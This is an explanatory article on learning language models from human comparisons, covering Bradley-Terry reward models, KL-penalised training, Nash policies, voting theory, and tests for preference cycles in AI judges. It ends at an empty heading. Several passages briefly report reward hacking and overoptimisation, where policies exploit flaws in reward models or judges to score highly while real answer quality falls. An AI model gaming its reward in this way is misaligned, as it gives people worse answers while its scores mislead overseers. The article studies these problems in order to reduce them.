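# Nash learning from human feedback and uncertainty-aware reward models for language models

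## The standard way to learn from human comparisons and its two weak points

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model to people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have used versions of it since. The method has two weak points, and a separate line of research addresses each. Nash learning from human feedback works directly with the comparisons instead of scores, while uncertainty-aware reward modelling tracks where the scores are unreliable.

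### From comparisons to scores

A prompt x is the text a person gives the model, and a response y is the text the model returns. The same prompt can lead to many responses, so researchers treat the model as a probability distribution over responses, π(y | x), and call it a policy.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a typical pair of responses to the prompt "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." A blunt response tells the person that they will be fine and should practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. A warm one acknowledges the stress, suggests doing one quick run-through and choosing one or two points to get across, and then encourages rest. No fact settles which is better. A labeller picks one, and the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response are added to the dataset.

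The record of a comparison leaves out the reason for the choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds a caution to check recent sources. The labeller preferred the second answer, perhaps because it was right, perhaps because it was fuller or more careful, but the comparison is recorded as the same single bit in every case. Comparisons became the usual training data anyway, because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

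To turn these records into a training signal, RLHF usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers y to y' depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 means a 50% preference, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give one motivation for this curve in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Suppose a person perceives each score with random noise added and picks whichever looks larger. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the logistic formula gives the exact probability of each choice.

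The scores come from a reward model. Engineers usually take a language model, replace its output layer with a small one that produces a single number, and adjust the whole network to minimise the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')),

where y is the response the labeller preferred. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes reward training as logistic regression on reward differences. If the model scores the warm answer one point above the blunt one, a labeller who picks the warm answer adds 0.31 to the loss and a labeller who picks the blunt one adds 1.31. Suppose 73% of labellers pick the warm answer. The average loss is then lowest at a gap of exactly 1. A wider gap would gain a little on the majority and lose more on the minority.

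This loss depends only on the gaps between scores for the same prompt, so adding any amount f(x) to the score of every response to prompt x leaves it unchanged. Scores of 3 and 2 for the warm and blunt answers fit the data exactly as well as 103 and 102. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such a per-prompt constant, and show that equivalent rewards lead to the same preferences and, in the training step that follows, to the same best policy. The ambiguity therefore does no harm in that step, but it makes the scores misleading if read as grades. A 4 on one prompt need not mean a better answer than a 2 on another, and two reward models can give the same answer very different scores while agreeing on every comparison. Measuring how far reward models disagree therefore requires removing the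 constant first.

### From scores to a policy

The obvious next step is to train the policy for the highest average score. With nothing to hold it back, though, the policy can drift toward strange text that the reward model happens to score well. RLHF therefore charges a price for moving away from the reference policy μ, the model as it stood before preference training. For each prompt, training looks for the policy that maximises

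E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ μ),

with the average taken over responses from π. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / μ(y | x)) over the policy's own responses; it is zero when the two policies match and grows as they part. The weight τ sets the price (many papers write β for it).

This problem has an exact solution. Define

π⋆(y | x) = μ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

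where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solve this for r, put the result into the objective, and the objective becomes τ log Z(x) − τ · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The policy has no influence on the first term. The second can never rise above zero, and it reaches zero only when π equals π⋆. So the best policy is the reference policy with every response reweighted by exp(r/τ). A per-prompt constant multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction alike, which is why it cancels.

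A smaller τ makes the best policy favour the higher-scoring answer more strongly. Suppose μ gives only the warm and blunt answers, each with probability 1/2. With a score gap of 1 and τ = 1, the best policy gives the warm answer 73% of the time, which matches the split among the labellers. With τ = 0.1, the odds of the warm answer rise to e^10, about 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost never gives the blunt answer, even though 27% of labellers preferred it.

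Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, so nobody computes π⋆ directly. Four methods do most of the work in its place:

- Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score, with no further training of the policy.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the current policy and makes them more likely when they do better than a separate value network predicted. It clips each update so that the policy changes gradually.
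- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value network. It draws a group of responses to one prompt and rates each by its distance from the group's mean reward, in units of the group's standard deviation.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs the closed-form solution backwards. The solution implies that r equals τ log(π/μ) plus a per-prompt constant, so DPO puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves.

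DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so a fault in that assumption affects DPO as much as it affects the other three.

### Where learned rewards fit in 2026

Developers now rely less on learned scores where a program can check the answer. In mathematics and coding, they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which reinforces correct results or code that passes a set of tests. They usually combine the two kinds of reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on rule-based rewards alone, and the model solved problems well but mixed languages in its writing. For the full R1 model, as Zeng and colleagues recount, DeepSeek added later stages with demonstrations and preference-based learning. Liu and colleagues see the two kinds of reward as complements because a checker covers correctness but leaves out tone, helpfulness and much of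 safety.

Comparisons still matter in domains where answers cannot be verified, but a language model often replaces the human labeller or the reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes feedback from people or AI, through a reward model or a model judge, as the predominant method in such domains. Using a judge does not avoid the problems of a learned score. In that paper's experiments, policies trained against judges that did not reason before scoring received higher and higher scores from those judges but, as training went on, lower scores from a stronger judge not used in training. This problem was much smaller with judges that reasoned first. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human comparisons to train a model that writes a grading rubric for each question.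 The model is rewarded when its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected.

### When no score fits

The Bradley-Terry formula is an assumption about people, and it can be false. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Under the formula, each of these preferences corresponds to a score gap of 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2, which means an 88% preference. If people prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no three scores can match all three numbers, even though the ranking is consistent. The extreme case is a preference cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

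Statisticians call this misspecification, and more data does not help. It can even make the result depend on an accident of data collection. If labellers compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted scores are 2, 1 and 0. If they compare only A with C and B with C, the scores are 1, 1 and 0, and the reward model now predicts a tie between A and B, which people do not regard as a tie at all. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, make the general point: even with unlimited data, the fitted reward depends on the policy that produced the responses for comparison. (When the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and the comparisons connect all the responses, this dependence disappears, because the true scores minimise the loss on every pair at once.)

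To fix this, Munos and colleagues learn a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt x and returns P(y ≻ y' | x), the probability that y is preferred to y'. Such a model can assign 73% to all three pairs without contradiction. It doesn't give each response a score to maximise, so training needs a different target. They choose the Nash policy, which wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy.

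### When a score exists but the estimate is off

Even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the reward model still has to learn the scores from a limited sample. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, a tiny fraction of the texts the reward model might later have to score. Some of its scores will be too high and others too low. These errors may hardly matter on a random response, but optimisation favours responses with high scores, including those whose scores are too high.

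If 16 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, best-of-16 picks the most overrated response, whose score is on average 1.77 points too high. Based on that score, people should prefer it to a typical response about 85% of the time, but the true rate is 50%. Training with a KL penalty also favors overrated responses. At τ = 0.1, a score that is half a point too high multiplies a response's weight by e^5, or about 148.

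The errors also tend to grow during optimisation. Liu and colleagues explain that the optimised policy produces responses that were rare or absent in the comparison data, so a reward model that is accurate on held-out comparisons may still score these responses inaccurately. They mention repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers as typical results. If optimisation continues, the learned score can keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls, which is known as overoptimisation.

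DPO has no explicit score to exploit, but it can also go wrong when there are few comparisons. Zeng and colleagues report a toy case with three possible responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of one half each and never produces the third. In the only comparison, the labeller preferred the first response to the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum for any policy that gives the second response zero probability and the first some probability. Such a policy can put nearly all its probability on the third response, which no labeller saw. Maximising a reward with a KL penalty cannot lead to that policy, because π⋆ gives zero probability to any response that μ never produces.

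The remedy for estimation error depends on distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is spread in the labels themselves, such as real disagreement between people, and more data would not remove it. With 100 independent labels comparing the warm and blunt answers, an estimate that 73% of people prefer the warm one has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is under half a point, but 27% of people still prefer the blunt answer.

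Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to distrust the score. A common way to estimate it is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same task and see where they disagree. Pessimism then lowers a response's reward in proportion to that uncertainty, so that a high score based on little data has less influence on the policy. Penalizing aleatoric uncertainty would instead steer the policy away from answers that people disagree about, even where the reward model correctly predicts how opinions split.

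Neither remedy automatically fixes the fault that the other addresses. Ten reward models trained on unlimited comparisons of A, B and C, all from the same mix of pairs, will converge to the same wrong score gaps. Once the per-prompt constants are removed, the models no longer disagree, so the penalty is zero. A preference model has to estimate a probability for every pair of responses from the same limited supply of labels, and a search for a policy that no other policy beats will favour responses whose chances of winning the model overestimates. Munos and colleagues list the potential to avoid reward hacking, where a policy earns high reward without doing what people wanted, among the advantages of optimising preferences directly. That seems fair for errors caused by reducing preferences to a single score, but errors caused by having too few comparisons carry over into the preference model.

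## Choosing between the highest-scoring policy and the Nash policy

Under a preference model, a policy's win rate depends on its opponent. One option is to fix the opponent, for instance as the reference policy μ, and maximise the win rate against it. But when preferences are cyclic, a policy that beats μ 90% of the time may lose badly to a third policy. Munos and colleagues therefore let the opponent vary and look for the policy that has the highest win rate against its strongest opponent.

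### The preference game

For two policies, let P(π ≻ π') be the average of P(y ≻ y' | x) when y comes from π and y' comes from π', over all prompts. The Nash policy solves

max over π of (min over π' of P(π ≻ π')).

This describes a game between two players. One picks π and receives P(π ≻ π'), and the other picks π' and receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'). Munos and colleagues assume that the preference model is antisymmetric, meaning P(y ≻ y') = 1 − P(y' ≻ y). For example, if 73% of people prefer the warm answer to the blunt one, 27% prefer the blunt one. Every policy therefore wins exactly half the time against itself.

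The guarantee of at least 50% follows from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. Whatever policy π the player picks, the opponent can copy it and hold the win rate to 1/2, so the max-min value is at most 1/2. If the opponent moves first, the player can copy the opponent's policy, so the min-max value is at least 1/2. The theorem states that these two values are equal in this kind of game, where the players may randomise and one player's gain is the other's loss. Both values are therefore exactly 1/2, and a policy that reaches the maximum wins at least half its comparisons against every rival.

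P(π ≻ π') is an average over the opponent's responses, so a policy that wins at least half the time against each single response also does so against every mixture of them. This makes small cases easy to check by hand.

A Nash policy can give bad answers even though it wins at least half the time against every rival. If every answer a model can give to a medical question is wrong, some mixture of those answers is still a Nash policy. Comparisons don't show whether people would accept either answer. Bradley-Terry scores don't show this either, because the data determine them only up to a constant for each prompt. The Nash policy's win rate is also an average over people, so a group making up 40% of the population could dislike the outcome on every prompt.

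### Three groups and no best answer

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two targets with three responses and three equally large groups of people. Group 1 always prefers y2 to y1, group 2 always prefers y1 to y3, and group 3 always prefers y3 to y2. Each group is indifferent in the other two comparisons and chooses at random. A randomly selected person therefore chooses y2 over y1 with probability 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. By the same calculation, y1 beats y3 and y3 beats y2 with probability 2/3.

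No group has circular preferences of its own. The example doesn't depend on indifference either, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose one third of people rank the responses y2, y1, y3, another third rank them y1, y3, y2, and the rest rank them y3, y2, y1. Every person now has a strict and consistent ranking, which a personal set of scores could represent perfectly, yet the three majorities are the same as before. (How often this happens with real labels is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

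With equal groups, the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. Munos and colleagues then shrink group 1 to a share of 1/3 − ε and enlarge each of the other groups to 1/3 + ε/2. With ε = 0.03, y2 beats y1 65.2% of the time, while y1 beats y3 and y3 beats y2 67.4% of the time. In a three-way cycle, the Nash probability of each response is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margin between y1 and y2 has shrunk, so y3 loses some probability:

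| | Nash policy | Highest-scoring policy |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.03 | y1 34.8%, y2 34.8%, y3 30.3% | y1 100% |
| ε = −0.03 | y1 31.8%, y2 31.8%, y3 36.3% | y2 100% |

If labellers compare every pair equally often, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores at ε = 0.03 are about 0.03 for y1, −0.03 for y2 and 0 for y3, so the highest-scoring policy always gives y1. When ε changes sign, y1 and y2 swap scores and this policy switches to always giving y2, although only a few per cent of the population has changed. The same change barely affects the Nash probabilities.

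The jump is that large only when there is almost no KL penalty. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability, score gaps this small produce a policy of 44% y1, 24% y2 and 32% y3. At τ = 0.01, y1 gets 95%. A moderate penalty would therefore hide much of the instability in practice.

Munos and colleagues consider the nearly even mixture better aligned with the diversity of people's preferences. This is reasonable for a question of taste, but the mixture is no more popular than the responses it combines. When the groups are equal, a policy that always gives y1 wins exactly half its comparisons against the mixture. The mixture's advantage is that no alternative beats it, whereas y2 wins two thirds of its comparisons against a policy that always gives y1. That advantage may matter little for some prompts. Someone who asks twice about the dose of a medicine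 wants the same answer both times, and the objective has no term for consistency.

### Disagreement without a cycle

The two targets can differ even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give a case with scores of 0 for y1, log 9 (about 2.20) for y2 and log 2 (about 0.69) for y3. These scores imply that y2 beats y1 90% of the time and y3 82% of the time, and that y3 beats y1 67% of the time. If the policy is unconstrained, both targets always give y2.

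Now suppose the policy must give y1 exactly twice as often as y2. A strong KL penalty could have roughly this effect if the reference policy had the same ratio. The policy then gets its highest average score, 0.73, by giving y1 two thirds of the time and y2 one third. Always giving y3 is also allowed, and scores 0.69 on average. But y3 wins 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99 of comparisons against the higher-scoring mixture, or 50.5%.

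The margin is tiny, but it has a general cause. A lead of four points counts twice as much as a lead of two in an average score, but it raises the win rate only from 88% to 98%. Maximising the average score can therefore favour a policy that occasionally wins by a lot and often loses by a little.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) places the highest-scoring policy and the Nash policy in one family. It replaces the game's payoff, the win rate P(y ≻ y'), with a function of it, Ψ(P(y ≻ y')). Setting Ψ(t) = t gives the Nash policy. Setting Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), the log-odds, gives ordinary score maximisation if the Bradley-Terry model holds. Under that model, the log-odds of a win equal the difference in scores, r(y) − r(y'), so the opponent's choice subtracts the same amount from every policy's payoff and doesn't change which policy is best.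 In this framing, moving from RLHF to the Nash policy involves two separate decisions about whether to assume that scores exist and how much more a 98% win rate should count than an 88% one.

### Two voting rules

Both targets connect to the much older literature on voting if responses are treated as candidates and labellers as voters. Munos and colleagues prove that a fitted Bradley-Terry model reproduces each response's true average win rate against the distribution of responses in the training data. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so ranking responses by score also ranks them by average win rate. If every pair appears equally often, this ranking matches that of the Borda count, in which a candidate earns one point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate.

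The Nash policy corresponds to a voting rule called the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras described in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. A lottery here is a probability distribution over candidates, and a maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats on expected majority margin. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the preference game has the same solution, provided that an indifferent person counts as half a vote for each side. Ordinary labels meet this condition if indifferent labellers choose at random. Developers then need to shuffle the order of the two responses, because people may favour the one they see first.

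The two rules can choose different winners even when the preferences contain no cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five voters and three colours. Two voters prefer red to green and green to blue, while the other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery chooses blue with certainty. The Borda count gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model fitted to these voters would score red highest.

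If green is removed, blue wins under both rules. Adding green changes the Borda winner from blue to red, even though every voter ranks green below red. Green is directly below red on all five ballots, as a slightly worse paraphrase of the red answer would be. A language model can phrase one answer in thousands of ways, and under the Borda count the number of paraphrases in the comparison data can decide which answer wins. Maximal lotteries are not affected by adding such near-copies.

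Maura-Rivero and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B to name its favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons for each population. They trained one copy with PPO on a reward model and another with self-play preference optimisation, which rewards each response for its average win rate against other responses from the same policy. For the five voters above, the PPO policy almost always answered red and the self-play policy almost always answered blue. Without green, both chose blue. When the voters' preferences formed a cycle, the self-play policy chose each colour about a third of the time, while the PPO policy chose only green.

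This confirms that the theory holds under gradient training, but it is far from a test on real text. Neither run had a KL penalty. The self-play run also used the true vote shares from the dataset, so it was not affected by the errors of a learned preference model.

Whether red is the wrong answer is also debatable. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call the result counterintuitive because a majority puts blue first. But red is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two voters out of five. If satisfaction falls in equal steps from first place to last, red gives the group more total satisfaction. Choosing blue means accepting majority rule, which doesn't account for how much the losing side minds.

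The more formal argument for maximal lotteries comes from Arrow's impossibility theorem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no deterministic rule can satisfy three modest conditions: the group's ranking of two candidates should not depend on a third, the group should prefer A to B if everyone does, and no single voter should dictate the result. As Maura-Rivero and colleagues report, Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved in 2020 that one rule meets lottery versions of these conditions while treating all voters alike, and that its top choice is the maximal lottery. Their theorem needs assumptions about how people compare lotteries, such as continuity, that cannot be tested with labels on pairs of single responses.

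### What happens to minorities

Nash policies only partly protect minority views, although some of the enthusiasm for them rests on the hope that they will. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) study the game with a vanishing KL penalty and no exact ties. They prove that if one response beats every other by a majority, even 51%, the only Nash policy is to give that response every time. Voting theorists call such a response a Condorcet winner. With two possible answers there is always a Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy always gives the panicking presenter the warm answer, and the 27% who prefer the blunt one never get it.

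The Nash policy mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner, so it matters how often that happens. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. They then consider at least three labellers who independently rank n responses under the Luce model, in which each labeller draws a first choice with probability proportional to fixed positive weights, then a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay within fixed bounds and the number of labellers is fixed, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks towards zero, roughly as 1/√n for three labellers and closer to 1/n for large panels.

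These results are weaker evidence against reward models than they first appear. Under the Luce model, the chance that a random person prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each score equal to the logarithm of a weight, so the population's preferences have no cycles. The cycles arise because a fixed panel votes on a growing number of similarly good responses, and some of its majorities differ from the population's by chance. A preference model trained on labels from many more people should learn the population's preferences. The theorem does show that a small panel's majorities are a poor guide to whether scores can represent the population's preferences. A simulation in the same paper is more relevant to cycles in a population. In it, about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among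 the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle.

The Smith set is the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group, and it exists even when no single response wins. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that a Nash policy never gives a response from outside this set. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of summarising the French Revolution, where many good summaries might together form the Smith set even though none beats all the others.

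This guarantee is more useful when the Smith set is small. If majorities between responses are essentially random, the Smith set tends to contain every response as the number of responses grows, and the guarantee then excludes nothing. A response in the Smith set can also have zero probability under the Nash policy. Liu, Long and colleagues construct an example with four responses in a single cycle, where the unique Nash policy splits its probability equally among three of them and never produces the fourth.

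Shi and colleagues work out which payoffs preserve these properties. The Nash policy finds a Condorcet winner whenever one exists if and only if Ψ gives a losing comparison less than Ψ(1/2) and a winning comparison at least Ψ(1/2). A learned preference model can therefore predict a 90% win where the true figure is 55%, and the Nash policy will still find the Condorcet winner, as long as the model has the right majority for every pair and predicts 1/2 when a response is compared with itself.

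For the Nash policy to stay inside the Smith set, a payoff Ψ that is continuous at 1/2 must also satisfy Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2). For a learned preference model, this means that its predictions for the two orders of a pair must sum to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including the one that Munos and colleagues trained, do not guarantee this.

Preference matching is a stricter standard of diversity that requires the policy to reproduce a target distribution reflecting people's different preferences. In the two-answer example, that could mean giving the warm answer 73% of the time and the blunt one 27%. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth, learnable payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium equal to such a target, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds. The score-based policy in the previous section matched the labellers'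 split only because τ was 1 and the reference policy gave both answers equally often. A developer who wants proportional answers needs a method other than changing the payoff.

### Strength of preference

A comparison shows which response a person prefers but reveals little about how strongly they prefer it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much utility users can lose as a result. In its model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model with those utilities, so a response with utility u beats one with utility u' with probability σ(β(u − u')). Here β sets how sharply choices depend on utility and is unrelated to the KL penalty. At β = 5, a user picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 about 99.3% of the time.

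The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the method's policy. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

Every standard method does badly in the following case. Suppose 19% of users value answer a at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the other 81% value a at 0 and each of the other answers at 0.1. At β = 5, a wins 49.5% of its comparisons with any other answer, because the larger group's mild preferences add up to a narrow majority. The other answers tie among themselves, so the Nash policy never gives a, and a reward model gives a the lowest score. Yet a has an average utility of 0.19, more than twice the 0.081 of any alternative.

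Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable if each user supplies only one comparison. With many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

β / (4σ(β) − 2),

which is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and close to β/2 when β is large. In the worst case the comparison data look identical whichever answer the minority loves, so even unlimited data would not help. Several comparisons from each user could in principle reveal who feels strongly. The bound still applies, however, to any method that gives little probability to a response that loses to all the others, and both RLHF and Nash learning are of this kind.

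The Nash policy achieves this bound exactly. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a response with utility u beats one with utility u' with probability at most 1/2 + β(u/4 − ℓu'), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. Averaging over users and responses gives the same inequality for two policies, with u and u' replaced by their average utilities. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, so a quarter of the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times that policy's. The highest average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's, which is the bound above.

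Score maximisation has a weaker guarantee. The figures below are for large β. In the last column, the policy must also stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash policy | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Highest-scoring policy | at least about β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially in β |

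The exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers compared in the data and the answers the policy gives. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, in which almost all the comparisons involve answer c. Because users differ, no single set of scores fits every pair, and the fitted scores are accurate for comparisons with c but rank a and b in the wrong order. The reference policy almost never gives c, and the KL limit prevents the trained policy from giving it much more often. The trained policy must therefore choose between a and b using the wrong ranking. The Nash policy avoids this error because it uses the win rate between a and b directly.

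The construction requires comparisons drawn from a distribution very different from that of the reference policy. If the two distributions are the same, Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss from score maximisation can be. The largest loss they prove for that case is about β, twice the figure for the Nash policy.

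## Testing for preference cycles and training a pairwise preference model

A preference model takes more compute to run than a reward model, and the extra compute is justified only if single scores misrepresent people's preferences. Developers can check this on a sample of labels before they change their training method. In published measurements, nearly all of them on AI judges, preference cycles are rare but smaller departures from the Bradley-Terry model are common.

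### A test on a sample of prompts

The test needs labels on every pair among several responses to the same prompt. A workable design has 200 prompts, five responses to each, and nine labels per pair from different people, who see the two responses in random order. Five responses make ten pairs, so this comes to 18,000 labels. The analysis has four steps:

1. Fit Bradley-Terry scores for each prompt. Five scores have only four independent gaps, while the labels estimate ten preferences, so there is plenty of room for the scores to fail.
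2. Compare the predicted preference with the observed one for each pair.
3. Check whether the highest-scoring response also wins a majority against each of the others. If it does not, as with the red and blue answers in the previous section, reward maximisation and the Nash policy will choose differently.
4. Count the cyclic triples and compare the count with what label noise alone would produce. Without ties, any longer cycle implies a cyclic triple among the same responses, so counting triples is enough.

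For the second step, let L(y, y') be the log-odds that people prefer y to y', and add them up around a triple:

C = L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each L is a difference between two scores, so the scores cancel and C is 0. In the earlier example, 73% of people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so C = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict 66%, 66% and 80%. The preferences still rank A above B above C, so counting cycles would miss this misfit.

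Sampling error makes C hard to measure on any one triple, so the test has to pool many triples. In this example, 100 labels on each pair give C a standard error of 0.39, so the 300 labels for one triple are only just enough to distinguish C from zero.

Noise also creates false cycles. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, with a gap of 1 between A and B and another between B and C. With one label per pair, the chance of seeing A beat B, B beat C and C beat A is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6.4%. The opposite cycle has a chance of 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88, which is also about 6.4%. About 13% of such triples will therefore look cyclic although none is. More labels help only if the responses differ clearly in quality:

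| Gap between neighbouring scores | False cycles, one label per pair | False cycles, majority of nine labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 21% |
| 0 | 25% | 25% |

A raw count of cycles therefore means little. To interpret it, one can simulate labels from the fitted scores, with the same number per pair as in the real data, and count the cycles in each of perhaps 1,000 simulated datasets. If the real data contain more cycles than 95% of the simulated datasets, noise around a single set of scores is an unlikely explanation. Scores fitted to few labels tend to be too far apart, so the simulations contain too few cycles and the real preferences look more cyclic than they are. Shrinking the scores towards zero, by an amount chosen on held-out labels, reduces this bias.

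Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two directions of a cycle are equally likely whatever the scores, as in the calculation above. In general, one direction is e^C times as likely as the other. So if repeated labels on the same triple keep producing cycles in one direction, noise is not the cause.

### How often AI judges contradict themselves

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models judge answers to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. They compared three language models at a time, showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the resulting probabilities. In one count, an average between 47.5% and 52.5% was a tie, and A beating C while both tied with B was a violation of transitivity. The other count had no tie band. The ranges below cover four sets of three models.

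| Judge | Violations with a tie band | Violations without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | 0.25–2.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | 0.25–2.0% |

The definition of a cycle affects these results more than the choice of judge does. GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly favoured an answer because of its position, so averaging over the two answer orders left many of its preferences near 50%. Those near-ties make up the middle column and provide little evidence about cycles.

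For GPT-4-Turbo, both rates were highest when the three models were similarly good. That set produced 68 violations with the tie band. Only one was among the 217 instructions (0.5%) on which the judge chose the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. The other 67 were among the remaining 588 instructions (11%). Position bias probably explains much of this difference, but responses to the consistently judged instructions are also likely to differ more clearly in quality.

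Asking the judge to reason before choosing did not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues found that it raised the number of consistently judged instructions from 217 to 301, but violations without the tie band also rose, from 23 to 47. Averaging over instructions was more effective. The overall win rates among 20 models contained no cycle when the judge saw each pair in both orders, although one appeared when it judged each pair once in random order.

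In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a much larger figure of 67.96% non-transitivity for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, but this is not a rate of cyclic triples. They draw an arrow for each preference and arrows both ways for a tie, treating a pair as tied if the judge's choice depends on the order in which the responses are shown. They then count every response from which a path of arrows leads to another response and back, provided the group linked by these paths has at least three members and is not entirely tied. If a judge ranks seven responses perfectly except for a tie between the best and the worst, all seven count as non-transitive, even though no triple is a cycle of strict preferences.

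Yu and colleagues used the same graph to clean training data for a smaller judge. Within each group of responses linked by cycles, they ranked responses by number of wins and dropped labels that disagreed with the ranking, which removed about 20% of the data. The trained judge's non-transitivity fell from 64.28% to 50.50%, while its agreement with human labels rose by only 0.6 percentage points. This cleaning makes sense if the contradictions are errors, but if they reflect real cycles, it removes information that a preference model is supposed to learn.

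### More than one ordering

Noise around a single ranking doesn't seem to explain all of these contradictions. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. The models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger US city and the isotope with the longer half-life.

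The test looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by at least the larger of the two margins. This condition is looser than the Bradley-Terry model, since it allows a 73% win rate on all three pairs and Bradley-Terry does not, but it is stricter than the absence of cycles. It holds whenever choices come from one set of scores plus independent noise drawn from the same distribution for every item. Chawla and colleagues simulated how large the violations would be under any such model and found larger ones in nearly all their data, even with the wording and order of the question held fixed.

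They then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry rankings, in which each choice follows one ranking drawn at random. Such a mixture can produce cycles for the same reason that three groups of voters can. The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

A model's choices can take several rankings to describe without reflecting several sets of values. City populations have correct answers, yet the choices of four of the seven models required more than one ranking. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the dominant one. These are errors about particular items, and a preference model trained on such a judge's labels would learn them.

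### A trained preference model and the missing human data

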